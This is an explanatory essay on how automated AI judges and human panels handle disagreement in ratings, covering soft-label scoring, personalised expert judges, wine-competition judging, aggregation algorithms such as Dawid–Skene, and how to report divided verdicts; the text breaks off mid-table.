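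Group prediction suits an advertiser who wants to know how many customers a poster will put off, while individual prediction suits a studio that wants a quick guess at what its art director would think. A group forecast of 60–40 can be right without showing which designers make up the 40 percent. Individual guesses can also give the wrong split for the group. Suppose each of ten designers has a 60 percent chance of preferring image A to image B. The best guess for each designer is A, so adding up the guesses predicts a unanimous panel, whereas averaging the ten probabilities gives the expected 60–40 split.

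### Scoring a predicted distribution

To train a judge for group prediction, researchers replace the pooled label with a soft label, which records the share of people who gave each rating. They then need to measure how far the judge's predicted shares are from the real ones.

One common measure is cross-entropy. If a share *p*ₖ of people gave rating *k*, and the judge gave that rating a probability of *q*ₖ, then:

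cross-entropy = −Σ*p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Lower scores are better, and a judge scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to a rating that many people chose. Another measure, Wasserstein distance, is the average number of scale points the judge's probability would have to move to match people's ratings.

Suppose six of ten designers give a poster a 5 and the other four give it a 1. Here is how three imaginary judges would score:

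| Judge | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the majority rating | 96% on 5, 1% on each other rating | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Names the middle rating | 96% on 3, 1% on each other rating | 4.61 | 1.94 |
| Expects a split | 58% on 5, 39% on 1, 1% on each other rating | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The first judge would score perfectly against the majority vote, and the second would score fairly well against the mean of 3.4. Both do badly here because they leave out a large group of designers. Even a perfect prediction would have a cross-entropy of 0.67, because the designers disagree with each other. Many researchers subtract that amount, which leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

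Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, prefer Wasserstein distance to KL divergence for rating scales because it accounts for the order of the ratings. If every designer gives a poster a 5, a judge that puts 96 percent on 4 and one that puts 96 percent on 1 get the same cross-entropy, but their Wasserstein distances are about 1 and 4.

It also matters whether researchers compare rating distributions for each item or for the whole dataset. Subasic and colleagues adjusted automated judges' scores so that, across a dataset, the judges used each rating about as often as people did. This made the overall distributions more alike, but the judges' ranking of the items matched people's no better than before. A judge could match how often designers give each rating without predicting which posters the designers disagree about.

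### The Learning With Disagreements competition

Learning With Disagreements is a competition in which research teams all work on the same sets of texts and predict how people will label them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which had two tasks. In Task A, teams predicted the soft label of each item. In Task B, they predicted the label that each annotator had chosen.

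In one of the four datasets, annotators rated how closely pairs of questions from the website Quora paraphrased each other. In another, they decided whether one sentence followed from a second, contradicted it or did neither, and they could choose more than one answer. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper from one of the teams, explains that entrants could use examples of each annotator's earlier labels and sometimes demographic details. On the two rating-scale datasets, the organisers scored group predictions by Wasserstein distance and individual predictions by how many points they were off.

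In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of each annotator's labels, had it predict that annotator's other labels, and combined the predictions into soft labels. The results were competitive with those of systems that predicted the distribution of labels directly. A developer who can predict individual annotators reasonably well may therefore not need a separate system to predict the group's distribution.

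### Training a judge on the whole spread of ratings

In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the spread of human ratings by minimising the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the human one. Human distributions estimated from only a few ratings are imprecise. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes altering these distributions slightly during training to make the judge less sensitive to such errors.

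Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared this approach with several others on 14 sets of human ratings. These covered qualities such as the coherence of a summary and how engaging a chatbot's reply was. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and human distributions for the model Qwen2.5-7B. With the version of the measure they used, 0 means identical distributions and about 0.83 means no overlap:

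| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 |
| Best method that only adjusts the judge's output | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering, which adjusts the model's internal state | 0.352 |
| Retraining the model, as Chen and colleagues do | 0.338 |
| Correction worked out from each item's own human ratings | 0.179 |

The untrained judge's output was far from people's ratings. Lyu and colleagues also tested a method that Steindl and colleagues proposed in 2026 for bringing a judge's output closer to people's soft labels. The method reduced the distance to 0.449, and a version that used log-probabilities reduced it to 0.396.

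Adjusting the model's output achieved 83 percent of the improvement that retraining did, even though the best adjustment method applies the same formula to every item. Much of the gain may therefore come from matching how people use the scale in general rather than from identifying which items divide them. The method in the last row of the table can't be used on new work because it requires the human distributions in advance, but it shows that the model could produce much closer distributions if it were given them.

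Learning the distribution with Human-Residual Steering also improved the judge's estimates of the average, raising the correlation between its expected ratings and people's mean ratings from 0.449 to 0.579. But the method needs human ratings for each criterion, and in early experiments, what a judge learned from one dataset transferred poorly to others. To predict how designers will disagree about posters, a developer would have to collect designers' ratings of posters.

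*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict where people will disagree. Five readers rated each of 500 accounts of emotional events, collected for the study, on 22 five-point scales, such as how urgent the situation was for the narrator. Four open models with up to 13 billion parameters then rated the same accounts several times, and the researchers checked whether a model's answers varied most on the scales where the readers' ratings varied most.

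The models found the most contested scale 3.4 to 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for picking at random. Telling the models about readers' backgrounds and personalities brought Qwen's distribution closer to the readers' (the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.99 to 0.94) but moved Llama's further away (from 0.98 to 1.09). Giving them written interpretations of the events improved the match for all four models, but none found the most contested scale more than 8.6 percent of the time.

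With only five readers, which scale looks most contested depends partly on chance, so even a perfect model would often fail to identify it. Sun and colleagues also did not run this test on the strongest models in their study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the problem extends beyond emotional stories. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research by Ni and colleagues, who found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement on several tasks.

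### Is the model unsure, or are people divided?

When an automated judge gives a poster a 50 percent chance of approval, it may be predicting that half of designers will approve, or it may have too little information to predict their views. Collecting more ratings would reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing information, but it wouldn't make the designers agree.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested the difference with dice, because their true odds are known. Lail works for Composo AI, a vendor in this field. The model GPT-5.6-terra read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Error runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2:

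| Information in the description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model gave its highest confidence ratings when it had no information and low ratings when it was almost exactly right, so a developer couldn't use these ratings to find the judge's mistakes. The model may have sometimes rated its confidence in the outcome of a roll and sometimes its confidence in the odds.

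Lail then used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled the logical relation between the two sentences in each of 3,113 pairs. The label distributions from random halves of the group differed by 0.158 on the same error scale. The model's predicted distributions had about three times that error, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90.

Lail instead estimates the judge's ignorance from existing human labels. For the dice, this estimate correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the rolls, so it separated the two well. On ChaosNLI, collecting more labels for the 10% of items with the highest estimated ignorance reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 when items were chosen by the judge's total uncertainty. The simplest rule, choosing the items with the fewest labels so far, reduced it by 14.3.

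A model's uncertainty can help predict whether people will disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared questions on which three annotators gave the same answer, split two to one, or all differed. Models were less certain on questions where the annotators agreed less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models also disagreed with one another much more about texts that divided people. Developers can use these signals to help decide which items to show to more people, but not to determine how many people hold each view.

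An automated judge's spread of probabilities across ratings can also be useful without matching the spread of people's ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that taking the mean of a judge's distribution gave better single verdicts than taking its most likely rating. This doesn't show that the distribution resembles the spread of human opinion.

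### Predicting one expert's scores

The idea of choosing whose verdicts count goes back to jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 to let dissenting annotators influence AI systems. The developer specifies who should sit on a jury, and the system predicts each juror's verdict and combines the predictions. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that an automated judge should model the preferences of a defined target population. Both approaches require the developer to state openly whose taste the judge represents.

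Hirota and colleagues tested individual prediction in their study of business ideas. AI systems had turned patents into 307 product ideas, and 27 experts in three technical fields gave them 3,109 scores in total. The six criteria included technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers then compared three kinds of automated judge:

- The zero-shot judge saw only the instructions and the scoring rubric.
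- The aggregate judge also saw up to nine ideas with scores from other experts.
- The personalised judge saw up to nine ideas with scores from the expert it had to predict.

The zero-shot judge's agreement with the experts was close to zero on many criteria, so the rubric alone didn't convey how they used the scale. The table compares the other two. Overlap is the share of an expert's top half of ideas that the judge also put in its top half, where random choice would give about 0.5. These figures come from a test with Qwen3 models, and the alphas come from a separate test with GPT-5 mini:

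| Criterion | Overlap, aggregate | Overlap, personalised | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Technical validity | 0.46 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Innovativeness | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| User need | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Market size | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

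The personalised judge did better than the aggregate judge on most criteria, with clear gains for market size on both measures. Its overall advantage was small, with an average overlap of 0.62 against 0.58. The aggregate judge was clearly better at picking the ideas an expert would find innovative. In some fields, innovativeness was one of the criteria experts agreed on most, and other people's scores are more useful when people share a standard.

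Some of the personalised judge's advantage in alpha probably comes from learning how severely an expert marks. Hirota and colleagues give the example of an idea for customising hospital record software. The expert and the personalised judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. The two judges described the idea in much the same way but gave it different amounts of credit. Severity doesn't affect overlap, so the gains on that measure suggest that the personalised judge also learned something about which ideas an expert prefers.

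The study tested both judges against individual experts, which favours the personalised judge. The results don't show that a company would choose better ideas by modelling its experts separately, because nobody knows which ideas would have succeeded.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, used scores from the same project to study nine experts more closely. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B give exactly the same score as each expert. The averages below are new calculations from the published results for each person:

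| Method | Average exact matches | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 2–34% |
| Examples of the expert's scores in the prompt | 27% | 11–44% |
| Small edits to the model, using the expert's background and a few scores | 29% | 20–39% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% | 22–46% |

Random guessing on the scales that Hirota and colleagues describe would match an expert's score about 24 percent of the time, so the best method was only modestly better than chance. Part of that gain could come from learning which score an expert gives most often.

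Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adding these criteria to the information used for editing the model raised accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and lowered it for the other seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores didn't help much either.

The researchers suggest that experts can't fully describe how they judge. They also note that the experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so some criteria may be justifications they came up with afterward. The editing method may also make poor use of long descriptions. The study used one small model and one editing method, so a stronger model might benefit more from the same criteria.

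When some of the experts rescored proposals about three months later, 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, 37.5 percent rose by one point and 25 percent fell by one point. Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that standards shift over time. They don't report how many scores they collected, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. A single repeat also isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change in standards from occasion noise.

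### How much of a preference can people put into words?

If experts could describe their taste completely, a developer could write it into an automated judge's instructions. To estimate how much of shared preferences can be described this way, Spangher and colleagues compared a full model, trained on the texts themselves, with one limited to written criteria.

For stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, for example, they measured how well each model separated stories with many upvotes from those with few. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5. The full model reached 0.79 and the criteria model reached 0.665. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria captured was therefore:

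(0.665 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5) = 57%

The missing part seems to matter in practice. When the two models picked different stories written for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. In AI-written stories, the criteria model gave more weight to dialogue, rising tension and a clear payoff, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A developer who selects stories by written criteria alone could lose some of the qualities that the full model weighted more heavily.

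Expert choices were easier to describe with written criteria than popular ones. The criteria captured all of the predictable preference behind editors' best-of lists of stories, although expert choices were often harder to predict overall. Written criteria tended to miss more of the predictable preference when more people were involved in a decision. This suggests that they could help describe what a small group of editors has in common.

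But the calculation covers only preferences that people share and treats each person's own taste as noise, so it can't show whether one editor could explain a lasting love of unreliable narrators. Lin and colleagues' results are more relevant to that question, though they come from only nine experts and a task very different from fiction.

Spangher and colleagues tested how well one model could convey a concept to another, across 1,270 concepts used in judging creative and professional texts. Models could already convey 321 of them, and were getting better at conveying another 884 as they became more capable. Performance on the other 65 had reached a limit, which GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than those in the main experiment, didn't exceed.

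Experts may also agree about a work's qualities but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined 21 cases in which seven raters disagreed about which of two AI responses was better. Pairs of raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6 percent of the time, but they agreed 92.8 percent of the time about which response did better on a particular attribute. The researchers therefore predicted each rater's verdicts by learning how much weight that rater gives each attribute.

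This approach could work well for designers who agree that one poster has clearer lettering and another has better colours. It is less promising when they rate those attributes differently. Among AI judges that chose different winners, agreement was 91.5 percent on harmfulness but 64.2 percent on factual accuracy. A high average can therefore hide disagreement about the attributes that matter most.

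### Does a personalised judge learn taste or noise?

An automated judge that learns from an expert's past scores also learns from the scores the expert gave while tired or distracted. With only nine examples, two careless scores could badly distort its estimate of the expert's taste.

Testing the judge on new works helps to distinguish an expert's taste from occasion noise. If the noise is independent from one score to the next, learning it from old scores can't help to predict new ones. Hirota and colleagues' personalised judge scored ideas from patents that weren't among its examples, so its success suggests it learned something stable. But a mood that lasted through all the scoring would still look like taste, so researchers also need to test the judge on scores from a later occasion. Even then, the expert's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be.

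Simulating a whole panel also risks giving a false impression of consensus, because the simulated members may resemble each other more than the real people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether arguments would change a person's belief. Their kappa with people's answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, but they agreed with one another considerably more.

Simulated members may also fail to resemble the particular people they stand for. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators' labels and explanations, then had another model guess which of four people each output was meant to imitate. On one dataset the guesses were only moderately better than chance, partly because the four people often cited the same evidence. The guesses were more accurate on another dataset, where people differed more in how they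 scored and explained.

The practical danger is that a company will treat a simulated critic's verdict as the real critic's opinion, which the critic may never see to correct. A simulated panel can also seem to provide more evidence than it does. When Lail combined the model's predictions with human labels on ChaosNLI, the best weighting gave each prediction about as much weight as five people's labels. Asking the same model to play a hundred annotators wouldn't make its prediction as informative as labels from a hundred people.

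## Should inconsistent or dissenting judges count for less?

Anyone who combines expert ratings, whether to award medals or to train an automated judge, has to decide how much weight to give each expert. A judge might get less weight for contradicting their own earlier ratings, which is a lapse by their own standard. They might also get less weight for disagreeing with the other judges, but that disagreement may only reflect a different taste.

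### Entrance tests for wine judges

The California State Fair, where Hodgson found that judges often gave the same wine different medals, once tested prospective judges. According to Lake Tahoe News' *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges State Fair wine competition*, they had to pass a sensory exam run by the University of California, Davis, and no other contest required such a credential of all its judges. Pucilowski (2019), who ran the contest for 26 years, writes in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* that the exam was meant to measure consistency, not whether someone was a good judge. Pucilowski concluded from eight to ten years of testing that no wine judge is very consistent. The fair has since dropped the exam.

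In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) proposed a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. The organiser chooses how many neighbouring awards, on the scale from no award to gold, count as similar. Hodgson and Cao calculated the probability of passing by chance for each choice.

The definition of consistency greatly affects how often a judge could pass by chance. Suppose a judge tastes three glasses of the same wine and gives each one of four possible awards at random. All three awards will match 6 percent of the time, but they will fall within two neighbouring awards, such as silver and gold, 34 percent of the time. An organiser who uses the looser definition therefore needs to repeat more wines. With four sets of three glasses, the random judge would meet the looser definition on every set 1.4 percent of the time.

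When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to judges at a major wine contest, few passed, and many who failed had extensive professional experience. Excluding the worst judges can't solve that problem. Hodgson and Cao questioned whether experts can judge wine contests consistently at all.

A judge can also pass the looser version of the test by giving every wine a bronze or a silver. Pucilowski considers this a sign of a poor judge, because someone who never rejects a wine or gives a gold can always adjust a score slightly to agree with the panel.

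Cao and Stokes's three measures would help to catch this judge, whose scores would show little random variation but also little ability to tell wines apart. Cao and Stokes suggest using the measures to train judges as well as to select them. The right response depends on which measure is poor. Adjusting the scores can correct bias, and repeated tastings can average out random variation, but no calculation can recover distinctions between wines that the judge never made.

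### Does a consistent judge stay consistent?

Accreditation is useful only if judges who pass once are likely to be consistent later. Suppose that 10 out of 100 judges are truly steady and pass 90 percent of the time, while the other 90 pass 10 percent of the time. On average, 18 judges will pass, but nine of them will have passed by luck. If all 18 take the test again, only nine will pass, and about eight of those will be steady. In this case, one pass would be weak evidence that a judge is steady, while two would be fairly strong evidence.

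The wine blog Wineanorak disputes that expert tasters are generally unreliable. It points out that the Australian Wine Research Institute regularly tests winemakers and show judges, and that some of them are very good and consistent. It also argues that many contests lack good enough judges. Testing the same people repeatedly could show whether they stay consistent. In the United States, Bodington reports a programme to monitor the 54 judges whose ratings he had compared, along with changes in contest procedure that might affect them.

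A blind tasting of French and Californian wines in Paris in 1976 offers some evidence of lasting differences between tasters. Domenic Cicchetti classed five of the eleven tasters as reliable and six as unreliable, and the same five were the most reliable for both the whites and the reds. If reliability in one tasting were unrelated to reliability in the other, the chance of getting the same five would be 1 in 462. But because the tasters scored each wine only once, "reliable" has to reflect how well their scores matched other tasters' scores, not whether they could repeat their own. The five may have agreed because they shared a skill or because they had similar tastes in wine.

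Cicchetti (2006), in *The Paris 1976 Wine Tastings Revisited Once More*, then found that the two groups' verdicts differed considerably from each other and from the verdict of all eleven tasters. Dropping the unreliable tasters would therefore have changed the result, but nobody can check whether the new result would have been more accurate.

### Should a consistent judge get more weight?

Even a perfect measure of self-consistency wouldn't tell an organiser how much weight to give each judge. Take two imaginary judges whose ratings vary equally overall but for different reasons:

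| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from shared taste | 4 | 4 |
| Variance from personal taste | 1 | 5 |
| Variance from occasion noise | 5 | 1 |
| Self-consistency | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with shared taste | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Although Judge B would do far better on a retest, one rating from either judge is an equally good guide to shared taste. A contest meant to measure what judges in general like should therefore weight the two equally. Judge B's ratings are more useful to someone who wants to learn Judge B's own preferences, such as a developer building a personalised automated judge.

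If judges differ only in how noisy they are, the noisier ones should count for less, but excluding them is usually wasteful. Suppose three judges each have an error variance of 4 and a fourth has an error variance of 12. The error variance of the panel's average is 1.50 if all four count equally and 1.33 if the organiser drops the fourth judge. It falls to 1.20 if the fourth judge stays but gets a third of the weight each other judge gets. In practice, the organiser has to estimate each judge's noise from a few works the judge scored more than once, and poor estimates could easily cancel out such a small gain.

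### How the Dawid–Skene algorithm treats dissent

Few AI studies retest their judges, so researchers often estimate a judge's accuracy from the other judges' answers instead. A standard method is the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers to the same question about a patient. It works like this:

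1. For each item, use the share of votes for each answer as a first estimate of the probability that it is correct.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each judge's error rates, meaning how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, taking the judges' error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

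The algorithm assumes that every item has one true answer and that, given this answer, the judges make their errors independently. These assumptions can be reasonable for factual questions. The algorithm gives almost no influence to someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random, but it can still use the answers of someone who has mixed up the "yes" and "no" buttons, because it in effect reverses them.

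This reversal causes trouble when people have different tastes. Suppose nine designers each choose the better poster in 20 pairs, each with one minimalist and one ornate poster. The minimalist poster is on the left in half the pairs. Six designers always choose the minimalist poster, and three always choose the ornate one.

The algorithm starts by giving the minimalist poster in each pair a probability of 6/9, or about 67 percent. It then estimates that the six designers are right two thirds of the time and the other three are right one third of the time. Next, it compares how well each possible answer explains the votes. If the minimalist poster is better, the probability of the nine votes is (2/3)⁹. If the ornate one is better, it is (1/3)⁹. The first number is 512 times the second, so the probability that the minimalist poster is better rises to 99.8 percent:

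| | First estimates | After one update | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the minimalist poster is better | 66.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of the six designers | 66.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of the three designers | 33.3% | 0.2% | 0% |

If the three dissenting designers hadn't taken part, and the other six judges had the same estimated accuracy, the odds that the minimalist poster is better would have been 64 to 1 after one update instead of 512 to 1. Each designer's vote for the ornate poster doubles those odds, because the designers vote so consistently that the algorithm counts their votes for the side they oppose. If they had tossed coins, their votes would have made little difference.

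The majority's answer explains all 180 votes no better than its opposite, in which the ornate poster is always better, the three designers are always right and the six are always wrong. The algorithm picks the minimalist posters only because it starts from the vote shares, so its final certainty adds nothing to the original count of six to three.

An advertiser who only wants to know which style most of these designers prefer would get the right answer. But an automated judge trained on the algorithm's output would learn to assign complete confidence to a choice that a third of the panel rejects. Real tastes are rarely this opposed. If the dissenters agreed with the majority about badly made posters and differed only over good ones, the algorithm might give their votes a small positive weight instead of reversing them.

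### Testing for a shared standard

Cultural consensus theory also gives more weight to people who agree with others, but it first tests whether everyone is answering by the same standard. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for researchers who ask people about their culture without knowing the correct answers.

In the simplest version, each person knows the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *D*, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. If two people match on a share *m* of the questions, then on average:

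2*m* − 1 = *D*₁*D*₂

For example, if two equally competent people match on 82 percent of the questions, the left side is 0.64, so each has a competence of 0.8. With three or more people, researchers can estimate everyone's competence from how often each pair matches.

If all the judges share one set of answers, a single factor should explain nearly all their agreement. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which Diederich and colleagues used to find schools of thought among their essay readers. By a common rule of thumb, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second. No judge should have a negative competence, either, because competence is a probability.

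The nine designers show why both checks matter. The left side of the formula is 1 for two designers with the same taste, who always match, and −1 for two with opposite tastes, who never match. One factor explains this pattern perfectly, so the panel passes the check on the size of the factors. But the three dissenters get a competence of −1, which shows that the model doesn't fit.

Now suppose the three dissenters ignore style and all choose by colour, so that they match the other six on half the pairs. No judge has a negative competence this time, but the panel fails because the first factor, with a size of 6, is only twice as large as the second, with a size of 3.

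If a panel fails the test, the researcher shouldn't calculate a single set of correct answers, but can still study each group separately. Passing is less informative than failing, because the test can miss a small minority. If only two of 20 designers chose by colour, the factors would have sizes of 18 and 2, and the panel would pass easily. The two designers would have a competence of zero and look as if they were guessing. A panel whose members all make the same mistake would also pass, as the inexperienced auditors might have.

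### Choosing annotators who agree

Researchers can also select judges before they analyse the ratings. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked an automated judge of writing against expert opinion. They recruited 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing, trained them on written guidelines and had them score AI-written texts from 1 to 5, with nine texts for each of 200 writing tasks. The researchers then paired the texts and found that the automated judge's preferences matched the experts' 88 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the type of task.

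Recruiting people for their background doesn't guarantee that they will agree, because it doesn't depend on how they will rate the texts. But selecting them by how closely they agree, for example by keeping only the five of 36 annotators who agreed most with the others, would raise agreement even if nobody's judgment had improved.

Some of the rise in agreement would be luck. Thirty-six people form 630 pairs, and if everyone answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about seven of those pairs would match on at least nine answers. The project could correct for this by selecting annotators on one set of texts and measuring their agreement on another.

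The rest of the rise could come from removing people with a different taste, and a second set of texts wouldn't correct for that. Among the nine designers, half of all pairs agree. The five who agree most with the rest all like minimalist posters, so they agree with each other 100 percent of the time on the original posters and would do the same on new ones. An automated judge that always preferred minimalist posters would then agree perfectly with these five, but it would contradict a third of the original panel every time.

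There are good reasons to select annotators for agreement. Some annotators rush or misread the instructions, and their ratings can mislead a developer. A publisher may also want an automated judge to apply its house style. An annotator who prefers another style is then wrong for the job, even if they have good taste. Selecting for agreement is much harder to justify if the developer describes the result as what experts think.

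When the aim is only to remove careless annotators, a hidden retest is a better filter than agreement with the other judges. Someone who clicks at random will usually contradict their earlier answers, but the three designers who prefer ornate posters won't, so they would stay on the panel.

### When should judges change their minds?

Organisers can also bring judges closer together through training or discussion. Under Pucilowski, State Fair judges tasted each wine in silence and recorded a score. They then compared scores, discussed the wine if necessary, and could change their scores. The score sheets included both scores, so anyone could use the first ones to measure how much the judges agreed before they influenced each other.

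Discussion is most useful when one judge has noticed something that the others can check. For example, cork taint affects bottles at random, so a judge who detects it can ask for a second bottle. The whole panel can then compare the two and revise their scores based on what they taste.

Pucilowski also asked judges to go along with the panel when a wine was well made but not in a style they liked, even if this meant moving from no medal to gold. This makes sense if the scores are meant to measure whether a wine is a good example of its style, because a judge who rejected it had scored personal taste instead, and the discussion corrected that. But if the scores are meant to measure how much experts like the wine, the new score only repeats what the other judges think.

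Some of the rules would have raised agreement regardless of the wine's quality. A judge who gave a "silver plus" was supposed to move to gold as soon as any other judge gave a gold. If three judges gave a silver plus and the fourth gave a gold, the panel became unanimous without anyone tasting the wine again. Pucilowski told judges to be brave enough to give a gold that their colleagues opposed, but also warned that those who never changed their scores wouldn't be invited back. Organisers may also have commercial motives. Judges have told Bodington that contest officials asked them to give more golds to please the wineries and attract more entries.

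The same distinction applies to training people to rate AI output. Showing designers what counts as "usable" can clear up a misunderstanding, while teaching them to mark down ornate posters removes a taste for ornament. Researchers could test what a discussion achieved by asking the judges to re-rate some of the works in private several weeks later. Judges who had only gone along with the group would tend to return to their original scores. Those who had learned to see a flaw should keep their new scores and notice the same flaw in works nobody had discussed.

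## How should disagreement be reported?

*Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) uses the white wines from a Paris tasting to show how much a total score leaves out. On 24 May 1976, nine French experts tasted six whites from California and four from Burgundy blind, and scored each out of 20. The organisers added up the scores, and Chateau Montelena, a Californian wine, won. Cicchetti's comparison of reliable and unreliable tasters used the same event.

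### The Paris tasting

Bodington took the scores from De Nicoló (2024), in *Wine ratings and commercial reality*. For the top two wines, they are:

| Judge | Chateau Montelena | Meursault Charmes |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre Bréjoux | 10 | 15 |
| Aubert de Villaine | 18 | 15 |
| Michel Dovaz | 3 | 12 |
| Odette Kahn | 16.5 | 16 |
| Claude Dubois-Millot | 18.5 | 15 |
| Raymond Oliver | 17 | 14 |
| Pierre Tari | 14 | 13 |
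| Christian Vannequé | 16.5 | 16 |
| Jean-Claude Vrinat | 17 | 14.5 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Bodington describes Montelena as having the highest total, but in these scores it ties with Meursault Charmes. Other accounts give Meursault Charmes 126.5 points. The two organisers left their own scores out of the result, and including them would have put Montelena one point ahead.

The totals hide a large difference in how closely the judges agreed. To measure it, Bodington uses an index of consensus:

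consensus = 1 − *s*²/*s*²ₘₐₓ

Here *s*² is the variance of a wine's scores and *s*²ₘₐₓ is the variance if half the judges gave the lowest possible score and half the highest. The index is 1 when the judges all give the same score and 0 when they split evenly between the two ends of the scale. For nine judges and a 20-point scale, *s*²ₘₐₓ is 112.5. Meursault Charmes had a variance of 1.75, so its consensus was 0.98, the highest of the ten wines. Montelena had a variance of 25.2 and a consensus of 0.78. Bodington calls this the second-lowest, but it is the lowest according to the standard deviations in the same paper, below the 0.79 of a wine from Beaune.

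The index doesn't show what kind of disagreement there was. Seven judges gave Montelena 14 or more, and most of the variance comes from Dovaz's score of 3. If five judges had liked the wine and the other four had each scored it 9.5 points lower, the index would have been the same.

Bodington then ranks the wines with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as if the judge picked a favourite from all the wines, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. Each wine's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the wines still available. If three wines have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that a judge ranks them in that order is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.30. The strengths add up to 1, so each one is also the estimated probability that the wine will be a judge's first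 choice.

This model ranks Meursault Charmes first, with a top-choice probability of 0.27, and Montelena second, with 0.24. Bodington considers these probabilities a more defensible guide than totals because they reflect how the scores are spread.

The judges' actual first choices were very different. Six of the nine gave Montelena their highest score, three preferred Chalone Vineyard, and nobody put Meursault Charmes first. The model ranks Montelena lower mainly because Dovaz placed it ninth. The model treats this as Dovaz passing over Montelena eight times in a row, which would be very unlikely if the wine were strong. Without Dovaz's ranking, Montelena would come first in the model and also lead the totals by nine points.

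Both methods therefore produce an order that depends on one person, and you can't see this from either result. De Nicoló's rating system sorts wines into ranked classes, so wines that the judges didn't reliably separate can share a place. That seems to describe these two wines better, since the average difference between their scores is zero, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

### What means and win rates leave out

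The same problem arises on the smaller scales common in AI studies. Four designers who all rate a poster 3 produce a mean of 3, and so do four who rate it 1, 1, 5 and 5. Bodington's index is 1 for the first set of ratings and 0 for the second. Four judges can produce a mean of 3 on a five-point scale in 85 ways.

Win rates have a similar weakness. Suppose ten judges each compare outputs from models A and B 100 times, and A wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. If every judge prefers A about six times in ten, the models have different strengths and any judge might choose either. But the total would be the same if six judges always preferred A and the other four always preferred B, which would mean that A suits one kind of judge and B suits another.

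The two cases also differ in how much they reveal about other judges. Let *p* be A's overall win rate, *J* the number of judges, *n* the total number of comparisons and *τ*² the variance of the judges' individual win rates. If the judges make equal numbers of comparisons, the standard error for a wider population of judges is:

standard error = √(*τ*²/*J* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *τ*²)/*n*)

If a researcher treats all 1,000 comparisons as independent, the standard error is always √(0.24/1,000), or 0.015. The last column shows the correct figure:

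| Judges' preferences | Treating comparisons as independent | Allowing for differences between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Each prefers A 60 percent of the time | 0.015 | 0.015 |
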